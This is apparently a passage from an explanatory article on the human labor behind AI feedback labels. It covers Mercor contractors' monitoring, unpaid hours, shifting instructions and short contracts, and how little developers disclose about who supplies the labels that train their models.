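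Mercor tracked contractors' activity with software that could mark time as unproductive, and the company could then deduct that time from their pay. Data companies say they need such monitoring to count hours accurately and to catch people using AI. But the retail specialist switched it off before turning to chatbots, and another contractor switched it off to read instructions unpaid so that he would appear to meet his targets. Recorded times may therefore be too short, which would make unrealistic deadlines look reasonable. A 2022 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* had already found that workers in poorer countries spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on such platforms, 7.8 of them unpaid.

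Instructions also changed or contradicted each other. When contractors on one project asked for guidance, managers sometimes replied with a meme that read "Use your judgment", although a wrong guess could cost them the job. InstructGPT's annotators got nearly the same advice, but they could ask the researchers about difficult cases. A contractor who fears dismissal and can't get an answer has good reason to guess what a reviewer will accept. The resulting label doesn't express the contractor's own view or reliably extend the designers' view.

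Short contracts make it harder to learn what the designers want. A screenwriter quoted by Longreads was hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, and the dismissals sometimes came while the screenwriter was typing a rubric. Mercor replied that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". The company has also said that many complaints come from people who expected a full-time job.

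These accounts aren't a representative sample, since people with grievances may be more willing to talk to reporters. Some contractors enjoyed the work, and one told Advisor Perspectives that they would never be paid as well again. The accounts also don't measure the quality of the labels. A company could measure it by giving similar tasks to similar experts with different time limits, then having independent specialists check the rubrics for missing criteria.

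### What developers disclose

Developers have published a good deal about who sets the standards for their models, and it is usually their own staff. OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude. Publishing these standards lets outsiders criticize them but doesn't give outsiders any part in setting them.

The division of labeling work is clearest in older research. For InstructGPT and the first Constitutional AI experiment, researchers reported who or what supplied the labels. More recent publications each cover one part of the process, such as the HealthBench criteria, the user clicks used to train the withdrawn GPT-4o update, or the examples Anthropic used to teach Claude ethical reasoning.

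None of these publications fully describes the feedback behind a current commercial model. A full description would include what share of the labels came from experts, crowdworkers, users and models, what instructions each group received, how often people overruled an AI label, and whether the company had tried training without the human labels. A company can truthfully say that experts helped train its chatbot without revealing whether they wrote the standard, checked a few hundred AI labels or tagged videos.

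The annotators can't supply the missing information. Mercor's contractors often know the developer only as "the client". Their confidentiality agreements forbid them to name the developer if they find out who it is, and let them describe their work only in general terms. A contractor may know that a deadline ruined a rubric, and a user may notice a fault in a chatbot's answers, but neither can find out whether the two are connected.
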